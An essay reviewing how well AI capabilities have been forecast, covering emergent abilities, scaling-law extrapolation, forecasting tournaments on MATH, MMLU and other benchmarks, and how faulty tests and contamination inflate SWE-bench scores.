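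Finally, the researchers produced jumps on purpose in small image-processing networks. One kind of network compressed and reconstructed pictures, and its average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted only the pictures whose error was below a cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire this ability suddenly. The experiment shows that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not how many of the jumps in BIG-Bench arose that way.

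Schaeffer made a stronger claim in public than the paper does, telling Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper explicitly allows that language models may have emergent abilities and concludes only that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages.

### Jumps that smoother scoring doesn't remove

One objection is that all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate. A ten-digit phone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person. For someone who needs the number, a rise from 11% to 90% perfect answers is a large and real change, even if the chance of getting each digit right has risen only from 0.80 to 0.99. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric may depend on what people want.

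This objection is correct about usefulness, but it doesn't remove the main benefit for forecasters. If the chance of getting each token right improves predictably, a forecaster can extrapolate it from small models and calculate when perfect answers will become common, even if usefulness changes suddenly.

A second objection is that some jumps remain when the scoring gives partial credit. Wei and colleagues had found this on three BIG-Bench tasks that they rescored with metrics including BLEU and ROUGE, which compare an answer's wording with that of a reference answer. However, simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that these two metrics can also create jumps. BLEU, for example, multiplies the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences, so an answer with no matching four-word sequence scores zero no matter how many single words match.

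For six BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found that loss on the correct answers was already improving while the ordinary scores were still flat. This supports the argument that emergence is a mirage created by the scoring. But on the three tasks with written answers, the loss began to fall faster at about the scale where the scores rose. All-or-nothing scoring can't change how fast the loss falls, so the models' predictions must have started improving faster at that scale.

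On the three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers rose together among the smaller models and diverged only at a larger scale. A forecaster tracking the loss on right answers would have seen steady progress but could not have told from it when scores would rise.

### Observational scaling laws

A gradual rise in scores can also look like a jump when there are few models to plot. GPT-3's two largest versions, for example, differ about 14-fold in compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto filled such gaps with models that other developers had already released (*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, 2024). They gathered the scores of 77 pre-trained models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K (maths problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks).

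Models from different families don't fall on a single curve when their scores are plotted against compute, because some developers get more ability than others from the same amount of compute. Ruan and colleagues therefore replaced compute with a few numbers derived from the benchmark scores by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that best capture the differences between models. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all the scores, though whether it amounts to a general factor is disputed. The second gives more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming.

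Within a family, each component S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

S = θ × log C + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families. A sigmoid then converts a model's three components into its score on some other task, with the same constants for every family:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)))

Ruan and colleagues fitted the β values and α to weaker models and compared the curve's predictions with the scores of stronger ones. By default, they split the models at the training compute of Llama 2 7B, about 8.4 × 10²² operations, which gave 47 models for fitting and 30 for testing.

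"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" tested four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. To keep the arithmetic predictions from being too easy, the paper fitted its curves only to models below a quarter of the usual compute cutoff, and left GSM8K out of the benchmark scores used to calculate the principal components. With many more models on the graph, the apparent jumps became smooth but steep sigmoids. Curves fitted to models that scored only slightly better than chance often correctly predicted where scores would start to rise sharply. Predictions from compute alone were much worse.

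The researchers published their fitted curves in May 2024 and tested them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up, which is good evidence that they hadn't simply adjusted the method until it matched known results.

They used the same method for agents, meaning models that carry out tasks over many steps. On two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, they held back the top tenth of models and fitted the curve to the rest. The held-back models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. The predictions were accurate even though the models used for fitting scored more than 10% lower, but three predictions are a small sample. Programming scores had a large weight for both collections.

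The method also predicted the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Wei and colleagues had classed this technique as emergent because it helped LaMDA only once training reached about 10²³ operations. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to weaker models' GSM8K scores with the technique and another to their scores without it, and could then predict how much it would help stronger models.

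All these predictions require the stronger model's scores on the standard benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's agent scores from its results on tests such as MMLU, which nobody could have known before GPT-4 existed. Their results are therefore strong evidence that one ability of a model can be inferred from its others, but much weaker evidence that future models can be forecast. To forecast a model that nobody has built, a forecaster must first predict the components from compute, which requires guessing how efficiently its developer will use that compute.

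*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a view on which an ability is emergent only if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating a scaling law. On that view, the four BIG-Bench tasks may have stopped being emergent in 2024, even though the models' scores had not changed, because forecasters had found a better way to predict performance.

### Bends that haven't happened yet

Ruan's curves worked on tasks where some weaker models were already slightly above chance. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, examined what happens when a curve bends beyond the available data. An ordinary scaling law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, apart from the level at which it finally flattens out. A broken scaling law joins several such lines with different slopes. With one bend, it is:

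y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f)

Here y is the error and x is the quantity that increases, such as compute or training data. The constant a is the lowest error the model can reach. When x is far below d, the last factor is almost 1 and the error falls with slope c₀, which changes to c₀ + c₁ when x is far above d. How gradually the slope changes depends on f. For a task that starts at chance level, c₀ is zero, so the curve is flat until x nears d.

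Caballero and colleagues compared their formula with four simpler ones on 20 sets of language results. Their formula extrapolated best on 75% of them, including seven of the ten from BIG-Bench. However, those ten cover only five tasks, such as converting units and understanding dates, and Wei and colleagues had listed all five as improving smoothly. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the disputed jumps.

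To test whether they could predict a curve with a sharp bend, the researchers trained a small transformer to add four-digit numbers. Performance started to improve much faster at about 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only when the fitting data included runs with at least 720 examples, even though each point averaged more than 1,000 runs. In a noise-free simulation, they still needed points up to about 415 examples.

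The formula shows why. When c₁ = 1, at a tenth of d, a gradual bend (f = 1) makes the last factor 1/1.1, so the error is already about 9% lower than it would be without a bend. With a sharp bend (f = 0.1), the difference is about one part in a hundred billion, which no benchmark could detect. Caballero and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently extrapolate past a sufficiently sharp bend that lies well beyond the data. This fits Owen's back-test on BIG-Bench, in which predictions were poor when only weak models had results.

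Performance that has changed smoothly so far could therefore still change suddenly in the next model. The mirage argument is a reason to think this is less likely on tasks where the smoothness comes from a sensitive measure such as loss, but it doesn't rule out a sudden change.

### Attempts to predict emergence early

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) proposes a way to use small models to predict how capable a model must be to score above chance on a task. Fine-tuning on the task lowers that threshold, and more training examples lower it further. Researchers can fine-tune small models on different amounts of data, fit a curve (an "emergence law") to the shifting threshold, and extrapolate it to the few examples used in an ordinary few-shot test.

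Suppose, with invented numbers, that models start to beat chance at a pre-training loss of 2.4 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, at 2.2 after 1,000 and at 2.0 after 100. If the pattern continues, a model with only ten examples should start to beat chance at a loss of about 1.8. This forecast assumes that the threshold keeps shifting regularly even with very few examples. It also requires a suitable dataset for the task, so it can't be made for an ability that nobody has thought to test.

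*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) cites this work as evidence that smaller models can have abilities that few-shot tests don't reveal. If so, some apparent emergence is a growing ability to use a skill from a few examples, and flat few-shot scores are even weaker evidence that the skill is missing.

Most extrapolation methods give a single best-fitting curve, which is a poor summary when results have been flat so far, because flat results are consistent with many different future trends. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) instead uses a Bayesian method, which can express how uncertain the extrapolation is. The curves it considers include some that stay near their starting level before they begin to improve.

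*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) also fits a "broken" law to loss, but its law is the sum of two falling power laws. On logarithmic axes, such a sum can only become less steep as compute grows, so it can describe a slowdown but not a sudden acceleration.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) makes the most ambitious claim, that researchers can predict emergence for a single training run, with calibrated intervals. That would be valuable because a developer usually trains its largest model only once, and an average over many runs may not describe that run. There is no consensus yet, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

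## Forecasts of scores on MATH and MMLU

People can also forecast a benchmark score by judgment, without a fitted curve. They look at the trend, consider what developers might try next, and put a probability on each outcome. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned such forecasts for several benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU. MATH, which his group had released, consists of school competition problems for which the model has to write out the answer. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Models beat the forecasts on both within a year, and later groups of forecasters often underestimated scores too. People still disagree about whether underestimating scores implies expecting general AI too late.

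### The contest of 2021

Steinhardt ran the contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. For each benchmark, they had to predict the best score that any model would reach by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave a whole probability distribution for each date, so Steinhardt could check how sure they were as well as how close they came. These are the central forecasts for June 2022 and the results:

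| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising pictures altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters expected scores of about 13%, 21%, 31% and 52% over the next four years, increasing roughly 1.7-fold each year. Steinhardt found even that surprisingly fast, but models nearly reached the fourth-year forecast in the first year.

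The timing of the 50.3% result exaggerates the forecasting error. Google announced the result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited one more day, the forecast for 2022 would have been too high. The forecast of 21% for 2023 would still have been far too low.

Both language results were outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the four intervals had been well calibrated and the results independent, the probability of two or more misses would have been about 5%. But MATH and MMLU both depend on progress in language models, so missing both is weaker evidence of poor calibration than that figure suggests.

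The contest also had practical faults. The prize money came to about $20 per forecaster per question, and Hypermind limited how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought that without the limit his MMLU interval might have included the result, but his MATH interval almost certainly wouldn't have. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a well-regarded group, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast for 2026, with no such limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50% by then.

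### What the forecasters missed

The forecasters had little to extrapolate from. One commenter recalled that the only MATH results at the time came from a fine-tuned GPT-2 and a few-shot GPT-3. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and predicted that substantial progress would take better algorithms. That prediction was right, but the better methods arrived within 16 months.

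Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, went through the reasons for Minerva's score:

- Minerva used chain-of-thought prompting, or step-by-step reasoning, which had only recently come into wide use.
- Google trained it further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, and kept the formulas that earlier data collections had often filtered out.
- It answered each problem many times and submitted the most common answer. This added almost 17 points, because there are many ways to get a problem wrong and few ways to get it right.
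- The largest version had 540 billion parameters and scored 7 points more than a version with 62 billion.

Model size was the least important reason that Minerva beat the forecast. In the figures Steinhardt cites, the smaller Minerva solved about 28% of the problems when it gave one answer to each, and 43% with majority voting. It had about a third of GPT-3's parameters, yet even its single-answer score was more than twice the forecast. Extrapolating from model size could not have predicted this, because most of the gain came from methods that no earlier model on the graph had used.

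Much the same happened on MMLU. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, scored 60.0% in December 2021. Less than four months later, DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.5% with a quarter of the parameters and much more training text.

Forecasters could have given a wider range, even though it would be unfair to expect them to have named these methods in advance. The same commenter pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA, an older test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. When few people have worked on a benchmark, a low score may reflect lack of effort as much as difficulty.

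### The second round

Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023 in a one-hour session with his research group. MATH scores had been rising by nearly 3 points a month and would have reached 85% at that rate. He assumed that progress would slow to 60% of that rate, which gave 71%. He also got 71% by listing possible improvements and guessing the value of each. He estimated a 12% chance of no significant progress, based on how often laboratories had published major models. He moved a little towards the Metaculus forecast and settled on 73%. For MMLU, his median was 82%.

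The results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, both from versions of GPT-4. They fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's forecast distributions, so he was slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023), he judged Metaculus's forecasts about as good as his own, or slightly better.

Hypermind's forecasters did worse. In July 2022, their median for MMLU was 72.5%, although existing models already made a higher score easy to foresee. Chinchilla held the record, but Minerva was about 20 points better on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the 57:

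67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2

A developer could have beaten Hypermind's median forecast for the following year just by combining the strengths of the two models. The MMLU result was again far outside Hypermind's range, while the MATH result was inside it.

Some forecasters were well calibrated in 2023, but the original group had improved on only one of the two benchmarks. Two results are too few to establish anyone's calibration. They do support the narrower conclusion that listing specific sources of improvement is a useful check on a trend line. Steinhardt's list included most of what happened, though he forgot that larger models would also have more training data.

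The question's rules also affected the error. OpenAI's paper with the 69.6% result described a better way to choose among many answers, which added about 10 points but used training data that the rules didn't allow. In August 2023, other researchers reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a tool for running code, which the ban on calculators excluded. GPT-4 could therefore score about 70%, 80% or 84% depending on which methods were allowed, and a forecaster with a good sense of AI progress could still lose points because of details in the rules.

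### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts on particular risks and others "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record on short-term questions. They forecast, argued with one another and could then revise. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, including four on AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had put on what actually happened:

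| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts were less surprised than superforecasters every time, perhaps partly because they followed the news. Steinhardt notes that in the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was only 55%, barely above what Minerva had just scored. They raised their forecasts later, presumably after hearing about Minerva.

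Experts had no such advantage across all 38 questions, where the two groups were about equally accurate. Both groups expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than actually occurred, so a general tendency to underestimate technology can't explain the AI results. On average, individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple program that extended the current trend, though the Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions concerned things that change slowly, which suits such a program.

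### The panel and the fifteen problems

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes FRI's next project, a survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The experts disagree a great deal. About half of the variation in their forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

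In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, so by this measure the median forecast was about five years too late.

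The benchmark's problems change over time, and GPT-5.2's score was for the set from the third quarter of 2025. Later sets may be harder, so a later model could score lower without being any worse. The forecast for 2026 was still too low, because the Forecasting Research Institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more.

According to a reader's comment, the set also had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would get five or more out of 15 by chance about one time in 20, and a record is more likely to be a lucky result because it is the best of many. The jump from one problem to five is probably real progress, but it is weak evidence of five years' worth of progress.

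Other forecasting questions provide stronger evidence of underestimation. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews the forecasts he made as a panel member. He predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most panellists expected. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gives 53% as the best LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2025, which is higher than FRI's figure. In the spring of 2026, while the survey was still open, METR's measure of task length almost reached the panel's year-end forecast.

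Todd gives two reasons for his error. He had been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often assumed something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also thought of scores in percentage points, even though a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

### The next score and what it implies

A forecaster can misjudge the next score, or can predict it correctly and misjudge what it means for the world. The two mistakes are independent, and a survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, shows them coming apart. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, most of them early in AI careers and expecting very powerful AI soon, forecast both benchmark scores and real-world outcomes for the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their medians with the results:

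| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
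| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters had no consistent bias on benchmarks, but they underestimated revenue by nearly half and overestimated public concern threefold. Some of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. Epoch AI calculates that even with the right figure, the faster growth rates that forecasters mentioned would have led to only about $19 billion. Sceptics of benchmarks would expect people who were roughly right about test performance to overestimate what customers would pay, but these forecasters underestimated it.

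Todd made both errors in his forecasts about AI and mathematics. FrontierMath scores rose faster than he expected. He also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and put only a 7% chance on AI solving a Millennium Prize-type problem by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one, on the Navier–Stokes equations. Mathematicians have not yet validated it. If it is correct, a perfect forecast of FrontierMath scores would not have prevented his second error.

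The reverse, expecting a high score but doubting what it means, is also common. In early 2026, the panel considered ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with people at forecasting. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' own score by 2028. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objects that FRI's short summary of these forecasts gives a very different impression from the full report. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' services, but its complaint is a fair reminder that predicting when AI will reach a benchmark score is different from predicting when it will have the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

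### Does too low on benchmarks mean too slow on general AI?

In a discussion below Lifland's *Personal forecasting retrospective*, one commenter argued that since the forecasts had all erred in the same direction, human-level AI would probably also come sooner than expected. The tournament results fit this argument. Superforecasters' benchmark forecasts were further below the actual results than experts' were, and superforecasters also gave a lower probability (1% against 9%) that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If both forecasts came from the same expectation of slow progress, the benchmark results are also evidence against the low AGI probability.

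Another commenter replied that a few results shouldn't change anyone's mind much, and cited an earlier analysis of Metaculus's AI questions that had found weak and inconclusive evidence of the opposite bias. That reply was stronger in 2022, before the misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. A better reason for doubt is that people can expect AGI to arrive late for reasons unrelated to scores. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. They disagree mainly about how much one can infer from benchmarks about how far off AGI is. In the 2025 survey, those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 forecast no more accurately than the others, and if anything slightly less so.

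Suppose a forecaster expects models to reach 90% on some test in 2030, and AGI 20 years after that, in 2050. Models reach 90% in 2026. If she still thinks that 90% leaves 20 years of work, she has to change her AGI forecast to 2046. But she may instead conclude that the test was easier than she had thought and that 90% leaves 24 years, so her forecast stays at 2050. Either response is consistent. The second becomes suspicious if she makes it after every surprise, because then no score could change her forecast. She can prevent this by writing down beforehand how many years of work she thinks 90% would leave.

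FRI's panel offers a partial test, since its members have now seen several such surprises. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters as a group had given lower benchmark forecasts than experts in 2022, but now expected AGI slightly earlier. Since the previous summer, both groups had also slightly raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040, superforecasters by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale and experts by 0.20.

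Those AGI dates depend on the panel's demanding definition, under which a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the date by which the experts gave AGI a 50% chance would be somewhere between 2050 and 2065. The question resolves by whether most panellists agree that AGI exists, so the forecasts are of opinion. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that the institute had already had to revise its first report on the panel, after the blogger titotal explained an error in how it presented a similar question.

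Nobody can yet score these forecasts, and the outcomes known so far are mixed. Revenue has exceeded even the figure in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic at around $65 billion. But events overall have moved at only 70% to 90% of that scenario's pace, and most forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now.

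## SWE-bench and the reliability of a rising score

SWE-bench tests whether a language model can repair real software. The best score was 1.96% in October 2023. By the end of 2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, an edited subset, was 80.9%. Forecasters in the AI Digest survey had expected 88%. However, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes so many faulty tasks that even an excellent programmer might not have reached 88%. That audit, a later one and several experiments on other benchmarks give some idea of how much a rising score can overstate the improvement in ability.

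### How a patch passes

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to code) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept those that maintainers had accepted and that both resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

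The model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the code as it was before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It writes a patch that specifies which lines to change. A program then applies the patch and runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others, typically about 50 per task, check that everything else still works. The patch gets credit only if it passes all the tests.

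In the 2023 tests, a simple search program chose which files the best-scoring model, Claude 2, would read, and it often missed the ones that needed changing. When Jimenez and colleagues supplied the right files, Claude 2 resolved 4.8% of the issues. When they also cut out most of the irrelevant code, the same model resolved 5.9%, about three times its score with the search program.

In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks whose descriptions and tests seemed fair. OpenAI chose them from 1,699 tasks, each reviewed by three software engineers. Unfair tasks had been keeping scores down, so part of the later rise came from removing them. The figure for early 2025 in this table comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

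| Date | Version | Leading models' score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Full SWE-bench | 1.96% |
| Early 2025 | Verified | 40% to 52% |
| August 2025 | Verified | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | Verified | 80.9% |

### Faulty tests and remembered fixes

The record score rose by only six points in the six months after August 2025. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

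In 49 of these, the tests require details that a good fix doesn't need. One issue is a request to make a program read type hints (labels for the kind of data a function accepts), and its tests require a function called "get_annotation". The original programmer chose that name, but the issue never mentions it, so a correct fix with any other name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests check for behaviour that the description leaves out. One description covers a single bug, but the original programmer fixed three, and the tests cover all three.

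The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, and the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't audit may include more. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed, partly because maintainers had accepted all the original fixes. Their acceptance is evidence that those fixes were good, but it doesn't show that a different good fix would pass the tests.

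OpenAI also found signs of contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them involves the software Django, and its tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that this parameter was added around Django 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every task, for up to 15 turns per task. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks.

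This is strong evidence that the models had trained on some of the material. OpenAI goes further and claims that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it, but it doesn't estimate how many points that exposure added.

Faulty tests lower the score and remembered fixes raise it, so correcting for only one of them can be misleading. Suppose a model scores 80% by solving 400 of the 500 tasks, including 31 of the 82 faulty ones. If it had failed those 31, its score would have been 74%. But if the faulty tasks are removed, its score is 88%, because it solved 369 of the remaining 418. Faulty tests can also make progress seem to stop. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%, so a forecaster who saw the record level off just above 80% could easily conclude that models had stopped improving when the faulty tests were holding the score down.

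### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. In its own check, OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in Pro than in Verified. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

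An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI had AI agents investigate each one, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Many of the faults resemble those in Verified, but some tasks have the opposite fault, with tests that check so little that an incomplete fix passes. This was the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agents.

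Broken tasks can account for at most about 60% of the rise. A gain of 57 points on 731 tasks means about 417 more tasks solved. In the worst case, the first model solved none of the 249 broken tasks and the last one solved all of them. The other 168 would still be sound tasks, and the share of sound tasks solved would have risen by about 35 points. Contamination or a better harness could have contributed to that remaining gain.

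A score of 80.3% is suspicious because at most about 73% of the tasks are sound, so models must have passed a good number of broken ones. Weak tests explain some of those passes, but by either count, too few tasks have weak tests to explain them all. The models probably met some unstated requirements by luck, by knowing how similar projects are written, or from memory.

Researchers have studied these and other sources of inflation separately, mostly on different benchmarks. Their corrections overlap, so one can't simply add them up and subtract the total from the SWE-bench record.

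### New questions of the same difficulty

The most direct test for contamination is to write new questions that are as hard as the old ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school maths problems. The new set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from language models, matched to the old ones in the number of steps and the size of the answers.

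The new problems matched the old ones well. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier. Two models from before GSM8k's publication also did about equally well on both sets.

Some later models, including most of the Phi and Mistral families, did up to 8% worse on the new problems. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did about as well on the new problems as on the original ones. Even Phi-2, which dropped 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so it hadn't merely memorised answers.

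Zhang and colleagues also measured how much probability each model gave to the text of the old test questions, as a sign of whether it had been trained on them. The correlation between this probability and the drop in score was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops gave the old questions fairly low probability, while the Llemma models' scores barely dropped even though their training data contained a few of the questions. Leaked questions are probably not the only cause of the drops. Some developers may also have collected training data that resembled the test.

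This doesn't reassure me about SWE-bench. A strong model can work out a school maths problem whether or not it remembers the answer, so remembering adds little. But a model can't use programming skill to work out that a hidden test requires the name "get_annotation". Contamination therefore helps most on tasks that don't give enough information to solve them.

### Practice at the type of task

Developers can also train a model on the kind of task in a benchmark without using any of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and don't consider it cheating. They compared 56 models with up to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, using this formula:

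score = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the compute used in pre-training, c is the point on the log-compute scale where models start to beat chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or 600,000 maths problems. The newer models' lead fell to about half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero. The older models had gained far more from the practice, presumably because the newer ones had already practised on similar material.

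This correction removes more than nine-tenths of the lead at equal compute, but models with more compute still scored higher. The result matters most for claims about algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues measured such progress by perplexity, and someone who repeated their calculation with benchmark scores could easily mistake practice for better algorithms.

One objection is that 600,000 maths problems teach mathematics as well as the format of a maths test, so an equal score after fine-tuning doesn't mean that the newer models' original lead was illusory. A second experiment better isolates the effect of format. Testers usually score HellaSwag and a school-science test by taking the answer whose full text the model gives the highest probability, and the newer models had no lead under this method. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead listed the options and asked the model to pick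 one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. The questions were the same, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the lead. Answering multiple-choice questions is also a real skill, unlike the shortcut that BERT learned, though it isn't the skill that MMLU is meant to measure.

Fine-tuning also made abilities on MMLU emerge more gradually, which changing the metric had not been enough to do. A later paper, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), finds a similar effect for reasoning. Fine-tuned models scored 27 points higher than their base models on average, but almost all of the gap disappeared once reinforcement learning had familiarized the base models with the task. Some gains from imitating a stronger model persisted.

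### Patches that maintainers would reject

Passing a real project's tests doesn't guarantee that a patch is good, even when the tests are good. METR asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers reviewed them as they would in their normal work, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for inconsistent reviewing.

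After this adjustment, maintainers would have accepted about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' acceptance rate was 24 points below their benchmark score (standard error 2.7). Maintainers rejected some patches only for poor style, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the issue.

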